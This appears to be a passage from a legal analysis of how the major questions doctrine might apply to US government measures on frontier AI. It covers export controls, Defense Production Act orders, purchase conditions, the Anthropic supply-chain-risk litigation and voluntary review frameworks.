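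Justice Gorsuch reads the 1936 case more narrowly. The law covered one class of goods and two countries. Before banning sales, Roosevelt had to find that a ban might help restore peace, and he had to consult other governments in the Americas. Congress had chosen the policy and left Roosevelt to decide whether the facts called for it. Gorsuch describes the statute fairly, though the Court's opinion went much further than the case required.

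Congress also writes narrow statutes about foreign affairs, such as its caps on most of the tariffs presidents may impose. Kavanaugh accepts this and says that courts enforce such limits as written. The three main statutes behind AI rules all contain such limits, including the DPA's restriction on controlling the civilian market and IEEPA's exemption for informational materials. Congress's general practice of delegating broadly cannot remove a limit it wrote into a particular law. That practice can help the government only where the wording is vague, as with "allocate" in the DPA or "in any manner" in the definition of an export in the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA).

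### Emergency statutes

In the tariff case, the government also argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes at all. Roberts replied that the government had already lost this argument in the student loan case, where it said that dealing with unforeseen emergencies was the "whole point" of the HEROES Act.

Roberts also drew on Jackson's concurrence in the steel case, which warned that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". The first emergency under IEEPA, which President Carter declared during the Iranian hostage crisis, is still in force more than four decades later. The government argued that courts cannot review a President's declaration of an emergency. If so, a broad reading of the statute would leave almost no check on when he used its powers. Roberts concluded that a Congress worried about losing its powers this way would likely use clear language when it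 gives up a large one.

Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of the tariff opinion, but the student loan ruling had a six-justice majority that included Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito. Kavanaugh did not argue in his tariff dissent that emergency statutes deserve an exception. A President who declared an emergency over the misuse of AI would gain access to IEEPA's powers, but he should not expect judges to read those powers more broadly because of the declaration. If he stressed that the danger came from abroad, he would be making the foreign-affairs argument instead.

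### The justices' competing exceptions

Kavanaugh pointed out that the Court had never before applied the major questions doctrine to a statute on foreign affairs. He relied mainly on two cases in which the Court had upheld presidential action on a thin statutory basis:

- In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the military was holding an American citizen who had taken up arms with the Taliban. Congress had authorized "all necessary and appropriate force" after the 2001 attacks but had not mentioned detention. The Court decided that the phrase covered it.
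- In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), President Reagan had suspended Americans' legal claims against Iran as part of the deal that freed the hostages. The Court found that IEEPA did not authorize this. It upheld the suspension anyway, because of the general tenor of related laws and because Congress had long tolerated presidents' settling such claims.

Kavanaugh thinks both rulings would almost certainly have come out the other way under the major questions doctrine. Gorsuch answers that in each case the President had some constitutional power of his own. Detaining enemy fighters is a traditional part of waging war, and the Court in 1981 believed the President had some independent power to settle claims by agreement. Gorsuch would therefore relax the doctrine where the President's powers overlap with those of Congress, but not merely because a statute concerns foreign affairs.

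Kavanaugh objects that the test would produce chaos because lawyers have never agreed on which presidential powers are "inherent" or "independent". Gorsuch thinks Kavanaugh's exception is worse because it has no clear limit. The power plant case was about climate change and the vaccine cases were about a disease, both worldwide problems, so a government lawyer could have called those cases foreign affairs too.

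Justices Gorsuch and Kavanaugh both cite Bradley and Goldsmith (2024), *Foreign Affairs, Nondelegation, and the Major Questions Doctrine*. The article opposes a general foreign-affairs exception to the nondelegation doctrine, but would have courts apply that doctrine less strictly where a statute relates to the President's own powers. Gorsuch cites it for the point that IEEPA has no obvious connection to those powers. Kavanaugh quotes its observation that the major questions doctrine should matter less in foreign affairs if its purpose is to work out what Congress probably intended. These uses are compatible, because the scope of any exception depends on why courts require Congress to speak clearly. A judge protecting Congress's powers will ask whose power is at stake, while one looking for Congress's meaning will ask how Congress usually writes such laws.

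Roberts did not fully adopt either view. He wrote that reversing the usual presumption "makes little sense when it comes to tariffs", because the Constitution gives the peacetime power to impose them to Congress alone. But he acknowledged that Congress may well intend to give the President flexibility in many security matters, and he left open "whatever may be said of other powers that implicate foreign affairs". That reservation matters for AI because none of the rules under discussion is a tax.

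Barrett joined Roberts's opinion and did not write separately about foreign affairs. Since she treats the doctrine as a way to understand a statute in context, evidence that Congress usually delegates broad power in foreign affairs should carry some weight with her. In a case that does not involve taxes, she may be the member of the tariff majority most likely to be persuaded by Kavanaugh's historical argument.

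Kavanaugh counted six justices who would not apply the doctrine in foreign affairs, by adding his own group of three to Justice Kagan's. His count is accurate, but it helps the government less than it seems to, because justices who do not demand clear authorization may still find that the statute does not authorize the measure. Kagan's group, for example, rejects the doctrine in every field and voted against the tariffs.

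Scholars disagree about how much the ruling changed. A year before it, Ezra (2025), in *Foreign Affairs Exceptionalism in Statutory Interpretation*, argued that the doctrine was unlikely to constrain presidents dangerously in foreign affairs, because the Court already applied something like its reverse there. Kristen Eichensehr, a law professor at Harvard, is more cautious in a forthcoming essay, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Eichensehr on the Major Questions Doctrine, Exceptions, and Foreign Affairs* (2026). She calls the ruling a rare loss for a President in a case related to foreign affairs, and argues that the justices' competing exceptions leave unsettled how, or whether, the doctrine will apply in later foreign affairs cases. She then examines disputes over international agreements, state laws that conflict with foreign policy, and presidents' settlement of claims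 against other countries.

*Major Questions About International Agreements* argues for treating international agreements differently from domestic policy. The executive branch has to bargain with another government, so Congress cannot instruct it in the same detail, and a court that invalidated an agreement could put the United States in breach of international law. If a President agreed with China to limit certain AI training runs and then used an old statute to carry out the agreement, he would have a stronger claim to an exception than a President who imposed the same limits alone. He would still need a statute that covered the limits, because American companies would have to obey them.

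### Whether an AI rule counts as foreign affairs

The government would find it hardest to show that an AI rule is a foreign-affairs measure. States compete over frontier AI, foreign spies want the model weights, and users live in almost every country, so an official could honestly describe nearly any AI rule as a response to a foreign threat. If that description were enough, the exception would cover nearly all regulation of the industry.

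*Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft*, a 2026 student note in the Harvard Law Review, traces how presidents have stretched security statutes toward domestic policy. One trade law lets the President restrict imports that threaten national security. Carter used it to stop Iranian oil during the hostage crisis, and Reagan used it against Libyan oil because of Libya's support for terrorism. In 2018 the Trump administration used the same law to impose tariffs on steel and aluminum worldwide because it considered domestic production insufficient. The note describes a similar shift for IEEPA, which presidents once used mainly to freeze foreign assets or impose embargoes.

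The note also finds that administrations tell voters these measures will revive American industry, but tell judges that they are foreign policy and deserve deference. A court reviewing an AI rule could likewise compare an official's press statements with the government's brief. The note concludes that courts should apply the major questions doctrine to such measures and stop giving them special treatment.

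Meyer and Sitaraman agree that nobody can cleanly separate foreign from domestic economic policy, but they reach a different conclusion. If courts exempt foreign affairs from the doctrine, presidents will use foreign-affairs statutes for domestic goals. If courts do not, judges will second-guess sanctions and trade controls, which they know little about, and their mistakes could damage national security. Meyer and Sitaraman expect the Court to apply the doctrine in some foreign-affairs cases and not others, and they blame the doctrine for putting judges in that position. In a passage that Ward quotes, they warn that the Court is "inviting dozens of *Youngstowns*".

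The disagreement is about whether a President who overreaches or a judge who knows too little about national security is the greater danger. The worry about judges is serious for sanctions on a foreign government. It is much weaker for a rule about which AI models Americans may use, because the main question is then what Congress allowed officials to do to a domestic industry, and judges answer such questions regularly.

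Kavanaugh's opinions leave unclear whether the exception covers the DPA. In 2025 he wrote of national security as well as foreign policy, and national security might include the DPA because Congress has defined "national defense" so broadly. In the tariff case he wrote mostly of foreign affairs, and he stressed that IEEPA expressly concerns that subject and that the tariffs did not apply to goods made in America. He also relied on the distinction in the 1936 arms case between internal and external affairs. By that standard, most of the DPA is internal. Section 721 lets the President block a foreign company from buying an American one, but sections 101 and 705 govern what American producers must supply and report.

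Ward doubts that a court would easily treat a multibillion-dollar order against a major American company as a matter of foreign relations or national security. That doubt seems justified even for orders to equip the military. Under Gorsuch's test, an order to supply a model to troops during a war that Congress had authorized would be the most likely to qualify, because the President would command the troops using it. But Truman also commanded the troops who needed the steel in *Youngstown*, and the Court still rejected his seizure of the mills.

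### Counting votes on three security measures

The justices' stated positions allow a rough prediction of how they would vote on three rules that the government could defend on security grounds. The counts assume the same nine justices who decided the tariff case, and are guesses about how they would apply views they formed in other disputes.

| Measure | Likely statute | Justices who might apply the doctrine | Likely result |
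|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on sending private model weights abroad | ECRA | At most three | Upheld, perhaps unanimously |
| Licence for releases to Americans, to prevent foreign theft | DPA | Probably six | Struck down |
| The same licence | IEEPA | Three | Struck down, probably by at least six votes |
| Reports from developers, because of rivalry with China | DPA, section 705 | Few or none | Largely upheld |

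The ban on sending model weights abroad is the easiest rule to defend, but the security rationale adds little to the defense. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito would not apply the doctrine because they would treat the law as a foreign-affairs statute. Thomas would also have no constitutional objection, because he regards foreign trade as a privilege that Congress may let the President control. Kagan's group would use ordinary interpretation, which already favors the government. Gorsuch would probably not grant an exception, since the power to regulate foreign commerce belongs to Congress, but he, Roberts and Barrett could still find the text clear enough to satisfy the doctrine.

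Such a ban could still fail for other reasons. If the President imposed it under IEEPA and a court decided that model weights were informational materials, the statute's exemption for those materials would defeat the ban, even if the threat were real and all nine justices agreed that the major questions doctrine did not apply.

The question is harder for weights that a developer wants to publish. A company cannot limit a file on the open internet to Americans, so an export ban would in practice stop its publication at home. Kavanaugh would probably still call this foreign affairs, because he accepts that most foreign-affairs measures have large domestic effects. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett would have more reason to demand clear authorization than they would for private weights. The government would need two votes beyond Kavanaugh's group, and would have to seek them from Kagan's group or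 Barrett. They would all notice that the Commerce Department has traditionally left published technology alone.

If the department required a licence before any frontier model was released to the American public, it might argue that Chinese laboratories would otherwise copy the model by querying it through American accounts, or that each wider release gives spies another chance to steal the weights. These dangers may be real, but the rule would still regulate what Americans sell to one another, even if the reason for it is foreign.

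Under the DPA, Kavanaugh would probably treat the licence as domestic and apply the doctrine, and Alito would probably agree. Thomas could do the same or object on constitutional grounds, since the licence would restrict ordinary trade within the country. With Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, that would make six votes against the licence. Kagan's group would not need the doctrine, because section 101(b), which limits control of the civilian market, would block the licence anyway. If Kavanaugh accepted the national-security rationale, section 101(b) would still apply, and he has said that courts enforce such limits as written.

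The government might prefer to base the licence on IEEPA, because Kavanaugh has already called it a foreign-affairs statute and his group would therefore not apply the doctrine to it. But IEEPA covers only property in which a foreign country or its national has an interest, and an American customer's subscription does not qualify. Government lawyers could argue that foreign shareholders, such as the Japanese company SoftBank, which has invested heavily in OpenAI, have such an interest, but that reading would let the President license the products of almost every large company in the country.

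Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett would surely demand clear authorization for a power like that. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson would probably reject it after asking whether Congress had ever delegated anything similar. All six voted against the tariffs, and they could rule this way without doubting the danger of foreign theft. In the tariff case, Roberts wrote for the Supreme Court that the justices claim "no special competence" in foreign affairs, and he ruled against the tariffs without deciding whether the emergencies behind them were genuine.

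A security rationale would help most with a reporting rule, though not by creating an exception to the doctrine. Kavanaugh would have little reason to treat American companies' reports about their own products as foreign affairs. But probably none of the justices would apply the doctrine, because a reporting rule is unlikely to count as major. They would then ask whether the reports serve the DPA's purposes. Rivalry with China gives the government a good argument that they do when its questions to companies resemble an ordinary industry study, such as those about computing power and the theft of model weights.

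The government could reasonably hope for eight votes on those questions. Thomas is the most likely to dissent, because refusing to report is a crime and officials, not Congress, would have decided who must report. Rivalry with China would not justify asking whether a chatbot gives biased answers to job applicants. The department would lose on that question under ordinary statutory interpretation, since the answer has no evident connection to the national defense.

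## Whether narrow, step-by-step or informal measures avoid the doctrine

A security rationale does little to protect a rule about which models Americans may use from the major questions doctrine, so officials have good reason to keep such a rule small or informal. They can limit it to the largest models, write to one company at a time, put the condition into a purchase contract, or ask instead of ordering. Whether this avoids the doctrine depends partly on whether a court considers the significance of the rule itself or of the power the agency claimed to issue it.

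### Thresholds that an agency sets for itself

*Utility Air*, the 2014 greenhouse gas case, is the leading decision on an agency that tried to narrow its own rule. Under the Clean Air Act, anyone building a plant needs a permit if the plant could emit 250 tons of a pollutant a year, or 100 tons for some types of plant. Those numbers suit pollutants such as soot, but the boiler of a large building can emit that much carbon dioxide. Once the EPA decided that greenhouse gases counted, it faced a huge number of permit applications from shops and schools. It therefore set a threshold of 100,000 tons for greenhouse gases and said it would consider smaller sources in later steps.

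Justice Scalia, writing for five justices on this point, treated the higher threshold as evidence against the EPA's reading of the statute. He reasoned that the reading was wrong if the agency had to rewrite the statute's numbers to make it workable. He also rejected the plan to proceed in steps, writing that the Court would not stand by while the EPA carried it out over several years. Justice Breyer, dissenting in part, would have read an unwritten exception for small sources into the act and let the EPA regulate the large ones.

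An AI rule that applied only above 10^26 training operations, the threshold in both the 2023 order and the 2024 proposal, would resemble the EPA's rule only in part, because the Defense Production Act (DPA) and the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) contain no numbers that the threshold would contradict. An agency with discretion over whom to survey can start with the largest companies, and the Court accepted in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that agencies usually address large problems piece by piece.

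Scalia's other objection, that the EPA's reading would bring an "enormous and transformative expansion" of its authority, also applies to AI. The EPA's restraint in using that authority did not save its reading. If the word "allocate" in the DPA lets officials license a model trained with 10^26 operations, it also lets them license one trained with a millionth as many. They could lower the threshold at any time, and would have good reason to as better training methods produced the same abilities with less computing power.

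The Court reasoned the same way in the eviction case. Although the CDC's ban did not cover the whole country, the Court asked whether the agency's reading of the law would also let it order, for example, free grocery deliveries for the sick or free computers for people working from home.

### Limits that come from the statute

Narrowing a rule can still help it avoid the doctrine if the limit comes from the statute's own subject. In *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022), the workplace vaccine case, the agency had exempted people who worked alone, at home or entirely outdoors, but the Court thought so few qualified that the exemptions barely mattered. It also objected that most lifeguards faced the same requirements as medics and meatpackers.

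The majority said the agency could issue targeted rules to protect researchers who handle the virus, or people whose workplaces are unusually crowded or cramped. It called such rules "plainly permissible" because the danger in those jobs differed in kind from the risk that everyone faces in daily life. The three dissenters replied that the agency has long regulated fire and poor sanitation, which people also face at home. They had a point, since the act does not require a hazard to be unique to work.

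The EPA's threshold limited only how far the agency would apply its reading of the statute for the time being, while a rule for virus researchers would rest on a reading that covers only the dangers of particular jobs. An AI rule needs the second kind of limit, one that comes from the statute. The DPA provides such a limit for questions to military suppliers about flaws in the models they supply, and ECRA provides one for a ban on serving Russian military intelligence, but a rule for "all models above 10^26 operations" has no such limit.

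A rule's cost still matters to some extent. The justices cited the actual cost of the student loan plan, and they could not cite a similar figure against a rule that costs little. But a low cost will not save a rule if the agency's reading of the statute sets no limit on its power.

### Rules that only collect information

Courts have long let agencies demand information. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld a demand that salt producers report how they were complying with a pricing order. The Court said an agency may investigate out of nothing more than "official curiosity", as long as the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is reasonably definite and the information is relevant.

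Rules that require companies to publish information are more vulnerable to challenge under the major questions doctrine. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission required public companies to disclose climate risks and, in some cases, emissions. Challengers invoked the doctrine, arguing that the commission was using its power over investor information to steer climate policy. The commission suspended the rule within weeks and stopped defending it in 2025, before any court had ruled on that argument. An AI developer could make a similar argument against a rule that required it to publish safety tests, if the rule's purpose was to change what it builds.

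A challenger to a rule requiring confidential reports to the Commerce Department would have to argue that the reports are the first step toward a licence. That argument should fail even before a judge who looks at how much power the agency claims, because a power to ask questions, however often officials use it, does not let them block a model. This limit is the design's main advantage and also its main defect, because officials who learn from a report that a model is dangerous cannot use the reporting rule to stop its release.

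### Named models and single companies

The letter that cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June named two models and one company. An order that narrow lets officials point to evidence of a specific danger, and its cost is easier to estimate than a general rule's. It may also fare better in court. The gun-kit rule survived in *VanDerStok* because the statute clearly covered at least one kit, and a model with proven hacking abilities might likewise give an AI order one clearly covered case.

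Naming a model does not explain why the statute covers it. The theory behind the June letter would have made foreign use of almost any cloud program an export. Names also go out of date because a developer can release a successor under a new name, and an order that covers all successors is close to a general rule.

The Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947) that agencies may generally choose between issuing a rule for everyone and deciding case by case. The Commerce Department does the latter when it sends "is informed" letters. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the department increasingly uses these letters, and that the chipmaker Nvidia received some in 2025 about sales to China.

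Some judges would find a major question even in a licence for a single company. In 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a private company to store used nuclear fuel at a site in west Texas. A federal appeals court threw out the licence in 2023, partly because it thought the disposal of nuclear waste was a major question. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court reversed that ruling because the challengers had not been parties to the licensing proceeding. It did not address the major questions argument, and the appeals court's view is no longer precedent.

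Singling out a company also creates legal problems that a general rule avoids. Since 1915 the Supreme Court has held that officials need not give a hearing to everyone a general rule affects, but when they act against one company because of facts about it, they usually must give it notice and a chance to respond. A targeted company can also argue that officials are punishing it for what it said. Anthropic won on both grounds in its dispute with the Defense Department.

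### Conditions on government purchases

The government may normally choose what it buys and from whom, so it needs far less authority to set terms for its own purchases than to regulate a market. President Trump relied on that distinction in July 2025, when he ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The order said the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market. Defense Secretary Hegseth's insistence on "any lawful use" was also a purchase condition, as long as the only penalty for refusing was losing the contract.

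In *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), the federal appeals court in Atlanta applied the major questions doctrine to a requirement for federal contractors. President Biden had required them to have their employees vaccinated against COVID-19, relying on a 1949 law that lets the President issue the policies he "considers necessary" for an economical and efficient system of government purchasing. Seven states and a builders' association sued. The court held that they would probably win, because contractors employ roughly a fifth of American workers and the law was meant for requirements on particular projects, not a general health rule. It kept the requirement blocked, but only for those who had sued.

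Two other appeals courts ruled against the vaccine requirement. A fourth upheld it in 2023 and said that the doctrine did not apply to the President, but that ruling was vacated after Biden ended the requirement. Older precedent is more favorable to the government. In 1979 the appeals court in Washington, D.C., let President Carter deny large contracts to companies that exceeded his supposedly voluntary limits on wage and price increases.

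A condition is safer under the doctrine the more closely it concerns the product the government is buying. The government can safely require the version of Claude on military networks to work in a certain way. Requiring a vendor to apply the same standard to the version it sells to schools would look more like the vaccine requirement, because the government would be using its own purchases to regulate everyone else's.

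### The "supply chain risk" label

When Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms, officials used the government's buying power against it. On February 27, 2026, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with it.

*Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the designation reached far because Amazon and Google, which run the cloud servers Anthropic depends on, are also Pentagon contractors. Endrias and Rozenshtein knew of only one earlier use of the powers behind such a designation, against a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported Russian ties. By contrast, Congress passed a law when the government wanted to keep its contractors away from equipment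 made by the Chinese company Huawei. Endrias and Rozenshtein called the Anthropic designation "a strong candidate for the major questions doctrine".

The courts have so far decided the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department mainly on grounds other than the major questions doctrine. The department relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. Section 3252 of the military code defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 instead refers to "any person", and its definition includes someone who might manipulate a product's design.

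In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the section 3252 label. She held that the section concerns covert sabotage and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The government's reading would have let the secretary label any supplier he found arrogant or difficult. Lin also found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors' business with Anthropic. Lin stressed that the department could still choose another supplier.

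The appeals court in Washington upheld the other label on September 25, by two votes to one. It had refused in April to suspend the label during the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from doing national security work, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. He reasoned that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

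The broader definition in the 2018 act probably explains much of the difference between the rulings. The Defense Department may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work. On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch.

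Government lawyers strengthened their position by conceding limits on the section 3252 label. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they told the California court that military contractors could still use Claude for other work, and even as a general tool for writing defense software. With those concessions, the label governs little more than what the Defense Department buys. Hegseth's original ban would have been much easier to attack as a major question, because it used military purchasing to decide whether a company could rent servers.

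### Requests backed by a threat

Officials do not need a statute if they only ask a company to do something. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, takes this approach with its voluntary framework for early access to models. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of a model's hacking ability to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". Developers may help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model after the government.

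The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details. A White House official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said they met the deadline, after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. On August 4 the administration briefed companies on the framework and told them it would not be public. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

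Excluding open models lets the government avoid the harder question of whether it can stop a developer from publishing weights. But critics on the left and right say the arrangement is voluntary only in name. The Center for American Progress says it amounts to licensing, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes a "de facto involuntary" system of approval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the arrangement could prove more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach.

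The evidence of pressure is circumstantial but fairly strong. After failing to persuade Anthropic to pause Fable, officials imposed export controls. Two weeks later, before the framework existed, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6. HSF Kramer describes the review as "voluntary" but backed by the threat of immediate export controls. But the companies may want some of this oversight. Anthropic's chief executive had called for more regulation of powerful models shortly before Fable came out, and there is no public evidence that anyone threatened OpenAI.

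To invoke the major questions doctrine against an informal request, a developer would first have to show that the request was really an order. Courts sometimes find that informal pressure from officials amounts to coercion. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of objectionable titles and mentioned possible prosecution. The Supreme Court treated this as censorship. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), it let the National Rifle Association sue a New York official who had allegedly pressed insurers to drop the group. Both cases were about free speech, so they would help a developer most if officials made their approval depend on what a model may output.

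Lin's ruling suggests that courts can review some informal measures. The government argued that Hegseth's social media post was not a final decision that a court could review. Lin held that the part about contractors was final because Hegseth had announced it himself, in unqualified terms and with immediate effect. That reasoning would be harder to apply to a private phone call asking for a delay.

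Proceeding step by step also makes the arrangement as a whole hard to challenge in court. In *Lujan v. National Wildlife Federation* (1990), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must challenge a specific agency decision, not an entire program. A developer could sue over an export control letter, but probably not over the combined effect of that letter, a secret framework and a request to a competitor.

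The industry agreement of September 29 is even looser. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls and independent audits. The White House announced no means of enforcing these promises, which Trump called "morally binding". If officials later punished a company for breaking one, a court would ask what statute authorized the punishment, since the promise itself would not.

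### When a court never reaches the question

Most challenges to federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside an action that exceeds the agency's authority. Congress has limited the use of that Act to challenge actions under some of the statutes behind AI measures.

| Legal basis | How a company can challenge the measure |
|---|---|
| ECRA | The Administrative Procedure Act does not apply, so only a much narrower claim and constitutional claims remain |
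| DPA | Ordinary review, although DPA regulations are exempt from the usual procedures for making rules |
| IEEPA, the emergency statute | Ordinary review of the agency that carries out the President's order |
| Section 3252 label | Ordinary review, unless the government restricts disclosure of its decision and a court accepts that this bars review |
| 2018 supply chain act | A petition to the appeals court in Washington, which applies similar standards |

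*FedEx Corp. v. Department of Commerce* (2022) shows how little judicial review remains under ECRA. FedEx, which carries millions of packages a day, argued that the department could not hold it liable for forbidden exports it had carried unknowingly. Because ECRA excludes the ordinary route for challenging an agency in court, FedEx had to claim that the department had acted entirely outside its legal powers. The appeals court in Washington ruled against FedEx, saying that such a claim succeeds only if the agency has plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition in the statute that is "clear and mandatory". In *NRC v. Texas*, Justice Kavanaugh compared claims of this kind to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football.

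The *FedEx* test nearly reverses the major questions doctrine, because the challenger, rather than the government, loses if the statute is unclear. ECRA's coverage of foreign users who send prompts to a model is unclear, so the same letter could fail under the major questions doctrine and survive under *FedEx*.

The Supreme Court has not said how the two tests fit together. A developer could argue that the doctrine protects the constitutional separation of powers, so claiming a major power without clear authorization is itself a plain excess of authority. This argument fits Gorsuch's account of the doctrine much better than Barrett's. But it conflicts with *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), where the Court held that an official does not violate the Constitution merely by exceeding the authority a statute grants. In Anthropic's California case, the separation-of-powers claim was one of the few that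 failed.

Legion, the legal software company that sued over the June letter, would have faced this problem immediately because it invoked the Administrative Procedure Act. Its best claim under *FedEx* would probably have rested on section 4817's exemption for informational materials, the kind of specific prohibition the test requires. But that claim would have defeated only one of the letter's two grounds.

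A challenger also needs standing, meaning an injury that the government caused and a court can remedy. A developer that receives an order has standing, and so does a customer like Legion that loses access because of one. If a developer limits a release at the government's request, its customers have to prove that the request caused the limit. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users claimed that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove their posts. The Supreme Court held that the users lacked standing because the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and the users could not trace particular removals to particular officials. A customer who wanted GPT-5.6 in June might have had a stronger claim to standing, because OpenAI said publicly that it was acting at the government's request.

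The government can also withdraw a measure before a judge rules on it. Legion dropped its suit once Fable was back, but it might have been able to continue. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government took a man off the No Fly List after he sued. The Supreme Court let his case go on because the government had not shown that it would keep him off the list.

The most common reason courts never rule is that the company complies. Violating ECRA can bring a million-dollar fine and twenty years in prison, so hardly any company would test a letter by ignoring it. The DPA protects companies that obey an order from liability to other customers for the resulting acts, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A developer also needs officials' goodwill for its next release. HSF Kramer concludes that cooperation may produce faster and better results than a lawsuit. Anthropic regained permission to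 offer its models in eighteen days, while its case over the section 3252 label took almost six months to reach a final judgment in the trial court.

### What companies and officials lose without a ruling

An export control threat can work even if it is unlawful. If a developer expects to lose several weeks of sales before a judge can act, it will accept a shorter delay even if its lawyers think it would eventually win in court. The disputed reading of the statute then shapes the industry even though no court has approved it.

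The burden falls most heavily on those outside the arrangement. A small developer cannot tell whether its next model will be a covered frontier model, or what reviewers would ask for. Semafor reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer because they know too little about the framework. Foreign customers cannot tell whether their access will last, and HSF Kramer advises businesses to plan for losing a critical model suddenly. CCIA, a technology trade association, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling on the 2018 act leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

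Measures that no one challenges may also help the government later, because past use of a power counts in its favor. The next time the Commerce Department restricts remote access to a model, it can cite the June letter as precedent. That precedent should carry little weight because it rests on eighteen days of one company's compliance, though a decade of similar letters would carry more.

The uncertainty also affects officials, who do not know whether ECRA or the DPA would let them stop a dangerous model if its developer refused. If they find out only in an emergency, a judge may have to decide within days on a thin record, while the model is already in use. In the steel seizure case, the Supreme Court took less than two months to rule, and the government lost.
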